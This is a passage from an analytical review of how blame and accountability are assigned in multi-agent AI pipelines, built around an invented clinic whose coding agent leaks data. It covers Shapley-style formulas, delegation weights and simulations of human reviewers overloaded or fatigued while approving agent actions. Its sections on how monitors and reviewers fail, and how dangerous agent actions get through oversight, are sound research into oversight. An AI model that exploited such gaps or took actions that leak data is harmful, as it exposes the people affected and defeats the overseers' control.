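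An invented example shows how this happens with the Shapley value. The clinic's checking agent is unreliable, and its misses cost $3,000 a month. The engineer can prevent them by rechecking everything, which takes $2,000 of her time. With a perfect checking agent and no rechecking, there would be no loss. If she doesn't recheck, her Shapley blame is $500 and the checking agent's is $2,500. If she does, each is assigned $1,000. Rechecking saves the clinic $1,000 but doubles her blame, because it would be unnecessary if the checking agent were perfect. Under marginal contribution, her blame correctly falls from $1,000 to nothing when she rechecks.

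Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this on an eight-by-eight grid with penalty squares. One agent steers a figure across the grid, and a second can override the first for a penalty, using its own model of what the first will do. The second agent performs best when that model is correct, so it should get the least blame then. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned blame this way, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

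In the other test, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. The team gains a point if at least *m* agents take the lower path and loses a point otherwise. All four always take the upper path. When *m* was 1, marginal contribution assigned the entire loss to each agent. When *m* was 2, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. The total blame under the Shapley value equalled the loss for every *m*.

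### A gap and diffusion with the same score

That constant total is a serious drawback for anyone looking for gaps, as an example with just the checking agent and the engineer shows. Suppose a leak costs the clinic 10. Under one rule, a change goes live unless the checking agent flags it and the engineer refuses it. Under another, either can stop it alone. If neither acts, the first rule leaves a gap and the second produces formal diffusion.

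| Formula | Both had to act (gap) | Either could have acted (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 and 0 | Any split of 10 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Average participation | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5 and 5 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

An agent's Shapley score is the average of what it saves across the two possible orders of correction. If both agents have to act, the first saves nothing and the second saves 10. If either is enough, the first saves 10 and the second saves nothing. Each agent's score is 5 in both cases.

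Changing to another formula of the same kind wouldn't help. The two agents are interchangeable, so any formula that assigns the whole loss and gives such agents equal shares must assign 5 to each in both cases. A formula that always assigns all the blame can't show that part of a harm belongs to nobody.

The Shapley value is nevertheless the usual choice for AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the canonical starting point for dividing up contributions. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to build training signals for teams of language models, and *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a version for very large populations to simulated societies. The Shapley value shares out all the credit, which makes sense for training a team, but a simulation meant to find gaps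 in accountability needs a formula that can leave some blame unassigned.

Marginal contribution doesn't always agree with counterfactual responsibility. If the engineer acts on 99% of flags and can't refuse anything else, a checking agent that stays silent about a leak isn't counterfactually responsible, but its marginal contribution is 9.9 of the 10.

Marginal contribution is also unreliable when the data are poor. The clinic would have to estimate its agents' policies from logs, and Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated this kind of uncertainty. They found that applying the Shapley formula to a best guess of the policies typically over-blamed agents, and did so more as uncertainty grew. They propose a cautious alternative that never blames an agent more than full knowledge of the policies would justify. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten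 guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

The cautious version of a formula leaves more of the loss unassigned as the evidence gets weaker, and the unassigned share looks the same as a gap in accountability. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even at fairly low levels of uncertainty. An investigator using them might conclude that nobody was responsible when the logs were just too sparse to assign blame. A rule-based simulation avoids this problem because the modeller wrote the agents' policies and so knows them exactly. Even there, the Shapley calculation requires the best possible policies for every group of agents, which is impractical for a large team.

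Tibebu and Shemtaga require the agents' shares of responsibility to add up to 1, but they also cap each agent's share at what it could foresee. If the caps add up to less than 1, some responsibility can't be allocated. In a feedback loop of *c* people and AI agents, they cap each share at 1 − *a*, where *a* is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop. At least 1 − *c*(1 − *a*) then remains unallocated whenever that figure is positive. With three agents and an autonomy of 0.8, each can bear at most 0.2, so at least 0.4 remains unallocated.

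They defend full allocation partly by arguing that an outsider can't tell responsibility that belongs to nobody from responsibility that nobody has traced. Requiring only half of responsibility to have an owner would raise the autonomy at which the conditions clash from about 0.67 to 0.83 in this loop, but wouldn't remove the clash. The cap itself is open to question because they derive it from how little the agents know about one another's behaviour, while an engineer can foresee a common kind of leak without knowing what any particular agent is about to do.

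### Weights for a delegation chain

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula specifically for delegation chains. Each link has a delegation degree α, the share of decision authority that passes down it. At 0 the lower agent only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review. An agent's accountability weight is the share of authority that reached it, multiplied by the fraction it didn't pass on:

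*w*ⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁)

The last agent has nobody to pass authority to, so its weight is simply the product of all the degrees.

Suppose the clinic's product manager passes 0.9 of the authority to the orchestrator, which passes 0.8 of its share to the coding agent, which passes 0.5 of its share to a helper. The orchestrator's weight is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The coding agent's is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the helper's is also 0.36. Sun states that the weights always sum to 1, but these sum to 0.9. The missing 0.1 is what the product manager kept, because the formula gives no weight to whoever starts the chain. In the proof, the terms cancel to leave the first delegation degree, α₁, but Sun writes 1. Giving the first delegator a weight of 1 − α₁ fixes the error. An auditor using the printed formula might mistake the missing 0.1 for a responsibility gap, although it belongs to the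 product manager, the only person in the chain.

The repaired weights always sum to 1, so they can't reveal a gap either. They also depend entirely on degrees that someone set before the leak, not on who made the mistake or who could have stopped it. If the orchestrator passes on everything it receives, its weight is 0, even if it chose the coding agent badly. By contrast, an agent can't pass on its liability at the fixed points of full liability that Tomašev and colleagues suggest.

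Sun also gives a ceiling for any single weight, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)ᵏ, where ᾱ is the highest delegation degree in the chain and *k* is the number of agents below the first delegator. In the example the ceiling is 0.999, which is too loose to be informative when the largest weight is 0.36. Sun plans to test the ceiling on 10,000 random chains but has reported no results yet. The test can't fail, because no weight can exceed the first delegation degree, which is below the ceiling. Adding up the weights in one chain would have been more useful.

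### A model built to match people's judgements

The formulas so far come from mathematics and legal or moral principle. In *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, Mao and Gratch (2012) set out to reproduce the judgements people actually make, drawing on attribution theory, the social psychology of how people explain behaviour. Their program starts with the agent that directly caused the harm. If a superior coerced that agent, responsibility moves to the superior, and the program checks whether the superior was coerced in turn. The degree of responsibility assigned to the last agent reached depends on whether that agent intended or foresaw the harm.

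In one example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant warns that this will split the force and suggests sending one. The lieutenant repeats the order, and the sergeant passes it to a squad leader under protest. The program shifts responsibility from the squad leader to the sergeant and then to the lieutenant. It assigns the lieutenant a high degree of responsibility for choosing the harmful option after a warning.

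Mao and Gratch first tested the program's intermediate steps. They gave 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California stories about a company whose new project harms the environment, and asked what the characters knew, intended and had to do. The program's agreement with the participants averaged a kappa of 0.732, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants also rated each character's blame from 1 to 6. When the chairman ordered the project despite a warning, they gave him 5.63 and the vice-president who carried it out 3.77. When the vice-president had some freedom to choose, they blamed him more than the chairman, at 5.20 to 4.13.

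A second study compared the program's verdicts with Chockler and Halpern's, using 27 people and four versions of the firing squad.

| Version | Whom most people blamed | Mao and Gratch | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commander, one live rifle | All the marksmen | All the marksmen | All the marksmen |
| A commander orders the shooting | The commander | The commander | The commander and all the marksmen |
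| The marksmen refuse, and the commander insists | The commander | The commander | The commander and all the marksmen |
| Each marksman chooses live bullets or blanks | Split: those with live bullets, with or without the commander | Those with live bullets | Depends on the context |

Mao and Gratch count the second and third versions as failures for Chockler and Halpern, which seems harsh. In both, the formula gives the commander a degree of blame of 1 and each marksman only 1/10, so it assigns the most blame to the person most participants blamed. The comparison ignored these degrees and used only the list of who was blamed. A crude rule that always blames the highest authority also matched participants' judgments in both versions. The samples were small, and Mao and Gratch wrote the stories to vary the same factors that their program uses, which gave the program an advantage.

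Unlike the other formulas, their program distinguishes between ordering an action and ordering the harm. The clinic's orchestrator ordered the stored copy, but the coding agent chose the public address, much as the marksmen in the last version chose their bullets, so the program would leave responsibility with the coding agent. Mao and Gratch's participants were judging human characters, though, and might not blame an AI agent in the same way.

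## Rule-based simulations of blame and accountability

Mao and Gratch's program stops once it has assigned blame. A rule-based simulation can also show how blame affects a group, or how often its members keep quiet about a problem. Modellers have used such simulations mainly to study people, and have based only a few of their inputs on measurements. They report how skilled a team becomes, how tense a group gets or how often someone helps, but not how often nobody is responsible for a harm.

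### Blame as a way to choose team members

Schein, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer*, asked how widely a group should spread praise after a success and blame after a failure. They began with seven studies of what people actually do, with 1,052 participants in all. After two basketball games between the University of North Carolina and its rival Duke, students ticked everyone they thought responsible for the result on a list of names. They ticked 60% of the winning team's list and 41% of the losing team's. The figures for four American football games were 36% and 24%. In an online word game, participants saw the same individual scores whether they had "won" or "lost", but on average they held 2.75 of their four teammates responsible for a win and 1.86 for a loss.

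One of the studies used a scenario resembling a delegation chain, in which a chief executive consults an adviser about a risky investment and orders a manager to oversee it, and a junior employee prepares the paperwork. On average, participants held 2.81 of the four people responsible when the investment doubled the company's value, and 1.77 when it bankrupted the company. The chief executive's share hardly changed, but the junior employee was 44 percentage points more likely to get credit for the success than blame for the failure.

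The simulation tests whether this habit is good for a group. It has 20 teams of 150 agents, each little more than a skill score drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1. In each of 10,000 rounds, two random teams compete. The program adds up each team's skill scores, with some random error, and the higher total wins. The winning team praises a fixed share of its members, and the losing team blames a fixed share of its own. These shares vary between teams to show which combination produces the most skilled team. By default, half of the blamed members are the weakest performers.

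In the simulation, a praised agent stays with probability 86% and a blamed one with probability 15%, and newcomers from the original pool replace those who leave. Schein and colleagues took both rates from their sixth study, in which 190 people played the word game and could replace teammates before the next round. The rates are the shares of teammates that players kept after holding them responsible for a win or a loss. The simulation is only partly calibrated, because Schein and colleagues chose the spread of skill, the amount of luck and the accuracy of blame themselves.

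Teams did best when they praised widely, with little further gain beyond about 80% of members, and blamed roughly 40% after a defeat. A team that blames 60 of its 150 members loses about 51 of them. Half of the 60 are its weakest performers, so replacing them with average newcomers improves the team. The other half are chosen at random, and losing them hurts once the team has become better than average. A team that blamed hardly anyone would keep its weak members, while one that blamed everyone would lose about 128 members after a single defeat, along with most of the skill it had built up.

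Schein and colleagues then varied three of their assumptions. In 11 runs, they varied how much blamed agents who stayed improved, from 0% to 100%. Wider blame became more useful as these agents improved more, but the best share to blame was still only 35% to 50%. In another ten runs, they varied the accuracy of praise and blame. Teams that knew more about who deserved what needed to praise and blame fewer people. The overall pattern was the same whether newcomers came from the original pool or from one that improved along with the teams. In every case, it was better to praise more widely than to blame. However, these runs did not vary the two retention rates, and the whole result depends on blame removing people.

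That assumption is partly wrong for AI agents. Schein and colleagues expected blame to reduce retention partly because people resent unfair blame and lose their commitment to the group. AI agents don't resent blame or resign over it. But the 15% rate measures dismissals by teammates, not resignations, and the clinic can dismiss its checking agent after a leak. A fresh copy of the same model with the same instructions has the same skill, so removing weak performers achieves nothing unless the clinic switches to a different model. A blamed copy also doesn't learn from the experience unless someone changes its instructions or retrains it, and then the change can apply to every copy at once.

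The simulation also has no equivalent of Bovens's forum, because nobody asks a losing agent to explain itself. Half the blame in the default runs goes to agents chosen at random. A clinic could follow the best strategy and still not know who should answer for a leak. Schein and colleagues describe the simulation as a tool for building theory and do not claim that people blame narrowly because it helps their groups.

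### Blame without fault

*An agent-based model of scapegoating* (Paes, 2025) leaves out fault altogether. Paes's model, revised in November 2026, follows the French thinker René Girard's theory that a group in crisis can restore order by uniting against a victim. It has 30 to 100 agents on a small-world network, in which most ties link neighbours and a few link distant agents.

The agents accumulate tension from a shared source of stress and pass it to their neighbours. When an agent and all its neighbours reach maximum tension, that agent accuses another, preferring isolated targets, and transfers its tension to it. Other agents may rally around the accuser. Once accusations have marked more than a tenth of the agents and at least one accuser has followers, the group expels a marked agent. The remaining agents attach themselves to the accuser, tension falls, and a new agent replaces the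 expelled one.

The two most important settings are "closure", the agents' reluctance to form new ties, which determines whether an expulsion happens, and scepticism, which determines when. Without the accusation rules, tension stays at its maximum and most of the population dies, while with them tension stays low and the harm falls on a few agents. But this is weak evidence that scapegoating calms real groups, because Paes wrote the rule that expulsion discharges tension. Paes also removed each rule in turn, compared the model with a null model, and ran it on six different starting networks. Those checks can show which rules produce the result, but not whether people follow those rules.

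An earlier description of the model mentioned empirical data only as a possible extension. The revised version comes with daily totals from eight anonymised episodes of online hostility, prepared for a manuscript submitted to the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. In the model's description, Paes does not report how closely the simulation matches these episodes or whether any parameter comes from them. Even a close match would show only that the model reproduces the rise and fall of hostility, not whether the targets deserved it.

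In the model, the expelled agent never creates the stress, so no causal test would make it responsible. The group blames the agent, but nobody is responsible for the original harm. If the clinic dismissed its engineer after a leak she could not have prevented, the director might feel that the matter was settled, but the next leak would be just as likely.

In Paes's model, any agent can start an accusation. Yu (2025) argues that in real hierarchies it is often leaders who deliberately redirect responsibility, and models scapegoating as a game in which a leader exploits certain members' exposed positions. Yu's model seems closer to a delegation chain, where whoever assigned the work may also explain what went wrong.

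Real blame networks are also more varied than Paes's rules suggest. *Mapping Responsibility Attribution in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2025) traces accusations among the organisations involved in the 2017 London tower block fire that killed 72 people. The manufacturers Celotex and Arconic and the architects Studio E were accused but made few accusations in return, while the contractor Harley was blamed and also blamed others. Responsibility was spread across the network, but blame passed through a few central organisations. A simulation of a leak involving three software suppliers would likewise need agents that can accuse one another, which an account of one isolated victim leaves out.

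### Why witnesses stay silent

Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, tried to derive behavioural diffusion from a motive instead of building it in as a rule. Their witnesses fear embarrassment, and each must decide whether to help someone who may not want help, for example by offering a bus seat to a person who may be pregnant.

Let *r* be the chance that any one person will disapprove. With *N* witnesses and one person who might need help, a witness who acts faces *N* possible critics. The chance that at least one disapproves is

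*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Acting brings a benefit if nobody disapproves and a harm if somebody does, while doing nothing brings neither. If *x* is the size of the harm divided by the size of the benefit, a witness acts when

1 − *s* − *sx* > 0

*s* rises with each additional witness, so people become less willing to act as the crowd grows, even if they don't think someone else will. Ng and Clifton took a typical value for *x* from studies of gambling with money, which suggest that losses hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. They first assumed that *x* follows a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

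The spread matters a great deal. The table shows the results of their formula with *r* at 15%. In both cases the average *x* is 2, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the "similar" witnesses and 2 for the "varied" ones.

| Witnesses | Share who act, similar | Chance anyone acts, similar | Share who act, varied | Chance anyone acts, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 88% | 99% | 73% | 93% |
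| 3 | 21% | 51% | 55% | 91% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 42% | 89% |

In both groups, each witness becomes less likely to act as others join. But a victim is nearly as likely to get help from four varied witnesses as from one, whereas if the four are similar, almost certainly nobody helps. A modeller who knew only the average could not tell which effect adding witnesses would have.

To test the model, Ng and Clifton gathered 42 experimental and observational studies. They describe this as validation in their abstract, but most of the studies compared only two or three group sizes, and the two decided they could not "in good faith" fit the model to them. Instead, they drew plausible curves beside the three data sets with at least six group sizes. The curves resembled the data on restaurant tips and donations to a relief fund. They did not match the data on replies to emailed requests, perhaps because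 people don't distinguish well between large numbers of recipients.

The curves that fit the data needed the wide spread of *x*, not the narrow one suggested by the gambling studies. Ng and Clifton could also get a similar shape with the narrow spread by letting *r* vary between people. Many of the data sets are equally consistent with a simple rule of diffusion, in which each person's willingness to help is proportional to 1/*N* or some power of it. The data therefore can't show whether witnesses fear embarrassment or expect someone else to act. In emergencies, there was no clear bystander effect.

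Ng and Clifton also let witnesses learn from how others react to an intervention. Bad reactions had much more influence than good ones, as psychological studies suggest they should. Learning strengthened the bystander effect and made the simulated curves match the data less closely.

Nobody has measured *x* for an AI agent, and a checking agent may not have anything like embarrassment. A developer might create a similar incentive by penalising false alarms during training. If so, using copies of one model could be especially risky. Ng and Clifton point out that if all witnesses had the same *r* and *x*, everyone would act in a group up to a certain size, and nobody would act in any larger group. With *r* at 15% and *x* at 2, two identical checking agents would both raise a flag, but three would all stay silent. The agents may not have the motive this prediction assumes, but researchers could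 test it by adding checkers one at a time.

Researchers who use language models to play the witnesses still have to choose a psychology for them. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) compares several designs of simulated person in a scene where someone has an epileptic seizure. Agents with one design took responsibility less often as the group grew, while agents with another took it nearly 100% of the time whatever the group size.

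In *Modelling the Impact of Organization Structure and Whistle Blowers on Intra-Organizational Corruption Contagion*, Nekovee and Pinto (2019) treat corruption as an infection that spreads through a company from a few "bad apples". They vary the shape of the hierarchy, where the bad apples sit, how easily employees become corrupt, and how many are whistleblowers. They found that corruption took hold more easily in flatter organisations. In a moderately tall one, whistleblowers made little difference when they were less than 5% of the workforce, but above that level they could prevent widespread corruption.

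The 5% threshold was found with that network and those rules of infection, so we can infer little from it about how many checking agents a pipeline needs. The model also outputs only the number of corrupt employees, not who is accountable for them. *Exploring the utility of internal whistleblowing in healthcare via agent-based models* (Rauwolf and Jones, 2019) examines the usual assumption that more reporting is always better. That assumption may be wrong, including for a checking agent whose flags pile up unread.

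### An accountability framework for networks of agents

The simulation closest to AI governance is in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025). The paper proposes software that oversees a group of agents. It logs their actions, looks for harmful patterns and intervenes, for example by changing an agent's rewards, limiting its actions or restricting its communication.

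The test is a game in which 10 or 50 agents on a small-world network compete for a resource that is replenished at each step. Its 16 configurations cover every combination of four settings: the number of agents, whether the penalty for hoarding is low (0.05) or high (0.2), whether the system redistributes part of the resource, and whether agents see some figures about the group as a whole.

Alqithami states in the abstract that the interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations, which would mean at least 15 of the 16. The results table does not show this, because it includes only the average reward and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. In the abstract, Alqithami also mentions experiments with up to 100 agents, but the table stops at 50.

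The Gini figures do allow a check on redistribution:

| Agents | Penalty | Agents see group figures | Gini with redistribution | Gini without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | No | 0.117 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.20 | No | 0.136 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.103 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.05 | No | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 50 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.20 | No | 0.019 | 0.162 |
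| 50 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.011 | 0.037 |

Redistribution was associated with lower inequality in five of the eight pairs, including all four with 50 agents but only one with ten. The rewards are harder to interpret. With 50 agents, the high penalty and group figures, the average reward was 240 with redistribution and 4 without it, but the table gives no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of this is due to chance.

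All 16 configurations include the framework, so the table can't show how much hoarding or inequality the framework prevented. Even a Gini coefficient of 0 would not mean that anyone was accountable, because the coefficient would be 0 if every agent hoarded equally.

Alqithami's longer follow-up, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), supplies the missing comparison between agents with and without the framework. The agents learn by trial and error with a standard algorithm called PPO. They play either a game in which taking too much of a shared resource is a violation or one in which contributing too little to a common pot is a violation. Across 324 combinations of settings and 87,480 runs, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the combinations, and the median reduction was 11.9%. The agents' total reward hardly changed.

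Alqithami's framework has a consistent but modest effect. In the main resource-sharing test with 50 agents, the violation rate fell from 0.754 to 0.626, so violations remained common. A fixed limit on what agents could take reduced the rate to zero, and it also produced higher rewards and less inequality. Alqithami treats this limit as an ideal for comparison, since it doesn't identify who was responsible. But where a designer can state the forbidden action in advance, as in this game, blocking it works better than working out whom to correct. The framework's advantage also shrank in large groups. With 500 agents, it reduced violations by only 1.5%, or by 4.1% when 5% of the agents were deliberately disruptive.

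Alqithami also tested the components separately. With 50 agents, detection alone left the violation rate at 0.754, the same as without the framework, and so did penalties alone. Patching, which adds a component that stops an offending agent from taking forbidden actions, lowered the rate to 0.627 without penalties. Removing the attribution step from the full framework eliminated the gain, presumably because the patches then had no targets. These results are hard to reconcile with Alqithami's conclusion that penalties in proportion to responsibility are sufficient, since penalising the responsible agents had no measurable effect in this game.

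The follow-up includes a responsibility score, which the 2025 conference paper only outlined. The software links two events when a statistical test suggests that one helps predict the other. It then traces every path from an agent's actions to the harmful event. A path with *k* links has weight 0.8ᵏ, so nearer causes count more. An agent's score is its share of the total weight.

Suppose the clinic's log links the orchestrator's instruction to the coding agent's change, the change to the engineer's approval, and the approval to the leak. The three paths to the leak have weights of 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8, so the orchestrator gets 26% of the responsibility, the coding agent 33% and the engineer 41%. The engineer's share is the largest only because she acted last. The checking agent gets nothing if its silence wasn't logged as an event. The clinic might not even be able to calculate these shares,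 because the statistical test needs a long series of repeated actions, which a single leak doesn't provide.

Alqithami proves that the scores always add up to 1, so, like Shapley values, they can't reveal a responsibility gap.

The framework did well on a different task. Alqithami planted disruptive agents in the games and checked whether the software could find them. When 10% of the agents were disruptive, the agent with the highest score was one of them in 97% of the cases that had a score. The first alarm typically came 71 steps after the disruption began, in games of 2,000 steps. This is a useful form of fault attribution, but every such run had a culprit because Alqithami had planted one. A test for responsibility gaps would also need runs in which no single agent was at fault, to see whether the software could report that instead of identifying a culprit.

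### Simulating delegation to AI

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) deals more directly with people who hand tasks to AI. It simulates people facing a stream of random tasks. Each person decides whether to rely on an AI system that is sometimes unavailable, and their own skill changes with practice. The main question is whether people who delegate with little effort are more productive in the short run but less capable when they have to work alone. The simulation is a deliberately simplified test of the framework's measures of dependence, and it does not measure accountability.

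A simulation of the clinic ought to allow for the possibility that the engineer gets worse at catching leaks as she relies on the checking agent. Suppose that 2% of changes contain a leak and that the engineer would at first catch 40% of them on her own. If the checking agent went offline, 12 leaks would reach the public in every 1,000 changes. After a year of relying on the agent, she might catch only 10%, and the same outage would let through 18. These figures are invented, but they show how a counterfactual test can mislead. Under that test, she remains responsible for every leak because she could have refused the change, even as she becomes less able to recognise a leak.

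An orchestrator has a similar difficulty when it chooses an agent for a job. Sun cites work by Prakash (2026) showing that sending tasks to the agents with the best self-reported quality fails badly when nobody can verify the reports. A simulation could let the orchestrator choose agents based on false reports and count the leaks for which nobody is responsible. It would also have to limit how many changes the engineer can read in a day, as models of human review capacity do.

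## Models of delegation networks and overloaded human approval

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, ask who is responsible for a change when agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them. Their answer depends on two conditions. A person or program has authority over a decision if it has the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises it as the decision-maker, whether or not it understands the decision. It has capacity if it can work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it might go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision *D* goes ahead and no entity *E* has both:

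Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E* ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

At the clinic, the coding agent has no right to deploy the changes it writes, though it may understand them. Authority over every change belongs to the engineer, who may not have time to understand what she is approving.

### More changes than anyone can read

Let *G* be the number of decisions that need approval each hour, and *H* the number a reviewer can properly verify in that time. If the engineer needs 15 minutes per change, *H* is 4. If the agents submit 40 changes an hour and she approves them all, she approves at least 36 of them, or 90%, without understanding them. That minimum assumes she reads four changes properly and approves the rest without checking them. If she divides the hour evenly, each change gets 90 seconds and she may understand none of them.

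In Romanchuk and Bondar's model, the vacuum occurs when *G* > τ*H*, where the threshold τ depends on the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewer's expertise and tools. Past this threshold, they expect approval to suddenly become a ritual in which the reviewer relies on signs such as passing tests. The log records an approval whether or not she read the code.

Hiring helps in proportion to the number of people hired:

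| Engineers | Changes understood per hour | Minimum share of 40 approved without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 0% |

The clinic could instead make one person answerable for everything it deploys in a day, an option Romanchuk and Bondar suggest. That person would be responsible for all 320 changes in an eight-hour day, but one engineer would still read only 32. If she chose those at random and 2% of changes leaked, she would have about an even chance of finding at least one leak. The regulator would have someone to question, but the releases would be no safer. The clinic could also limit the agents to four changes an hour, or let them deploy by themselves and accept liability as a company. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that this last option formalises the responsibility vacuum for individual decisions instead of removing it.

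They also write that their argument needs no empirical calibration of τ, since some volume of decisions will exceed any fixed capacity. That is true, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because the model implies that a gap exists at some volume without specifying which. If the clinic had no trouble at 40 changes an hour, the threshold might be 60.

The gap also depends on their definition. The engineer could have refused any of the 40 changes, so she is counterfactually responsible for every leak among them. Even "capacity" is ambiguous here, because she had time to understand any one of the 36 unread changes but not all of them.

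Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks can widen the gap. Passed checks are quicker to read than code, so a busy reviewer relies on them and reads less of the code. Over time she also becomes less familiar with the code, which lowers *H* itself. They do not measure this effect, and they count decisions, whereas the clinic cares about harms. Suppose the agents submit 4,000 changes in 100 hours and 2% of them, or 80, leak. The engineer reads 400 at random and catches 8 leaks, so 72 go live. New checks then block 60 of the 80 leaks, but she trusts the checks and reads only 100 changes. The share of changes she approves unread rises from 90% to about 97%, while the number of leaks that go live falls from 72 to about 20.

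### Reviewers who ration their attention or tire

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, offer a more gradual account. Their reviewer glances at an AI-written draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and checks it only if

π > θ / (κ*K*)

Here θ is the loss from making everything else in the queue wait, κ is how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk, and *K* is the loss if an error escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unread and spends less time on those she does check. This is rational because each minute of checking delays other work. In one illustrative calculation, risky drafts become more common, and the resulting congestion raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. This suggests that faults at the clinic would get through in changes that look routine, such as one meant to speed up a page, because those would be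 among the first the engineer stopped reading.

Errors missed in review also create more work later. In another of their examples, a draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts later need correction, which raises the average time per draft to 0.85 hours. A reviewer who seems able to handle two drafts an hour can therefore sustain fewer than 1.2. The clinic could measure these times from its own records to get a better estimate of *H*.

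Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. A guard program scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, then either allows it or sends it to the reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches a set number of reviews. After that, her reliability drops by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan ran this model on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases.

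| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send to her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was always worse than sending her about two-thirds to three-quarters of them. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on data from people. The result also shows how counting responsibility gaps could mislead a designer. If the reviewer sees every action, she is counterfactually responsible for every dangerous one that gets through, so there are no gaps, even though more dangerous actions get through than when she sees about two-thirds to three-quarters.

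Extra staff may also help only for a while. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes that the review load, which is the number of items multiplied by the review time per item, must stay within capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity once postpones overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. The clinic, by contrast, decides how many agents it runs, so it can slow them down.

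To calibrate these models, the clinic would need to know how review quality falls as volume rises. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking, among other things, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The clinic could estimate τ by raising the volume until reviewers catch a smaller share of the planted errors. Such evidence is scarce because research on how people actually oversee AI is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

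### How errors travel through a pipeline

Capacity models treat the agents as a single source of changes. Modellers draw the pipeline as a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each hand-off, to find the hand-off where a fault gets through. Alqithami's simulated agents also formed a network, but they competed for a resource rather than delegating work.

The simplest calculation concerns the length of a chain. If each hand-off loses a share ε of what the user wanted, the share lost after *k* hand-offs is

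1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Assuming that ε is 3% and that no agent repairs an earlier mistake, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a loss of 14.1% over five agents and 26.3% over ten. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents do repair some mistakes. They passed answers through chains of language models and scored them for claims that lacked factual support. Over three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A longer chain may therefore remove one kind of error and add another.

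Each extra hand-off adds a party who touched the work and a link that an investigator has to recover. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the fraction of actions whose full chain can be recovered, and the average depth recovered. If the clinic's software had an independent 95% chance of recording each hand-off, it would have a complete record of about 77% of chains with five hand-offs.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents work on separate branches and any one mistake spoils the result, the whole fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent. Eight coding agents that each leak 2% of the time produce at least one leak in about 15% of jobs. An orchestrator that caught 70% of the leaks would reduce this to about 5%. Cross-checking seems to help in practice. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams whose members challenged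 one another's answers reduced errors by 22.7% on average, while agents working independently increased them by 4.6%.

A second path between agents can also keep a task from failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study with 29,000 runs in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks because another path preserved the evidence, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%.

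A second route can also let a leak bypass an agent that would have stopped it. In a chain, each extra agent that can refuse to pass the work on adds to formal diffusion. Parallel branches can instead leave a gap unless someone has the power to stop both, for example when either of two engineers could approve a leaking change.

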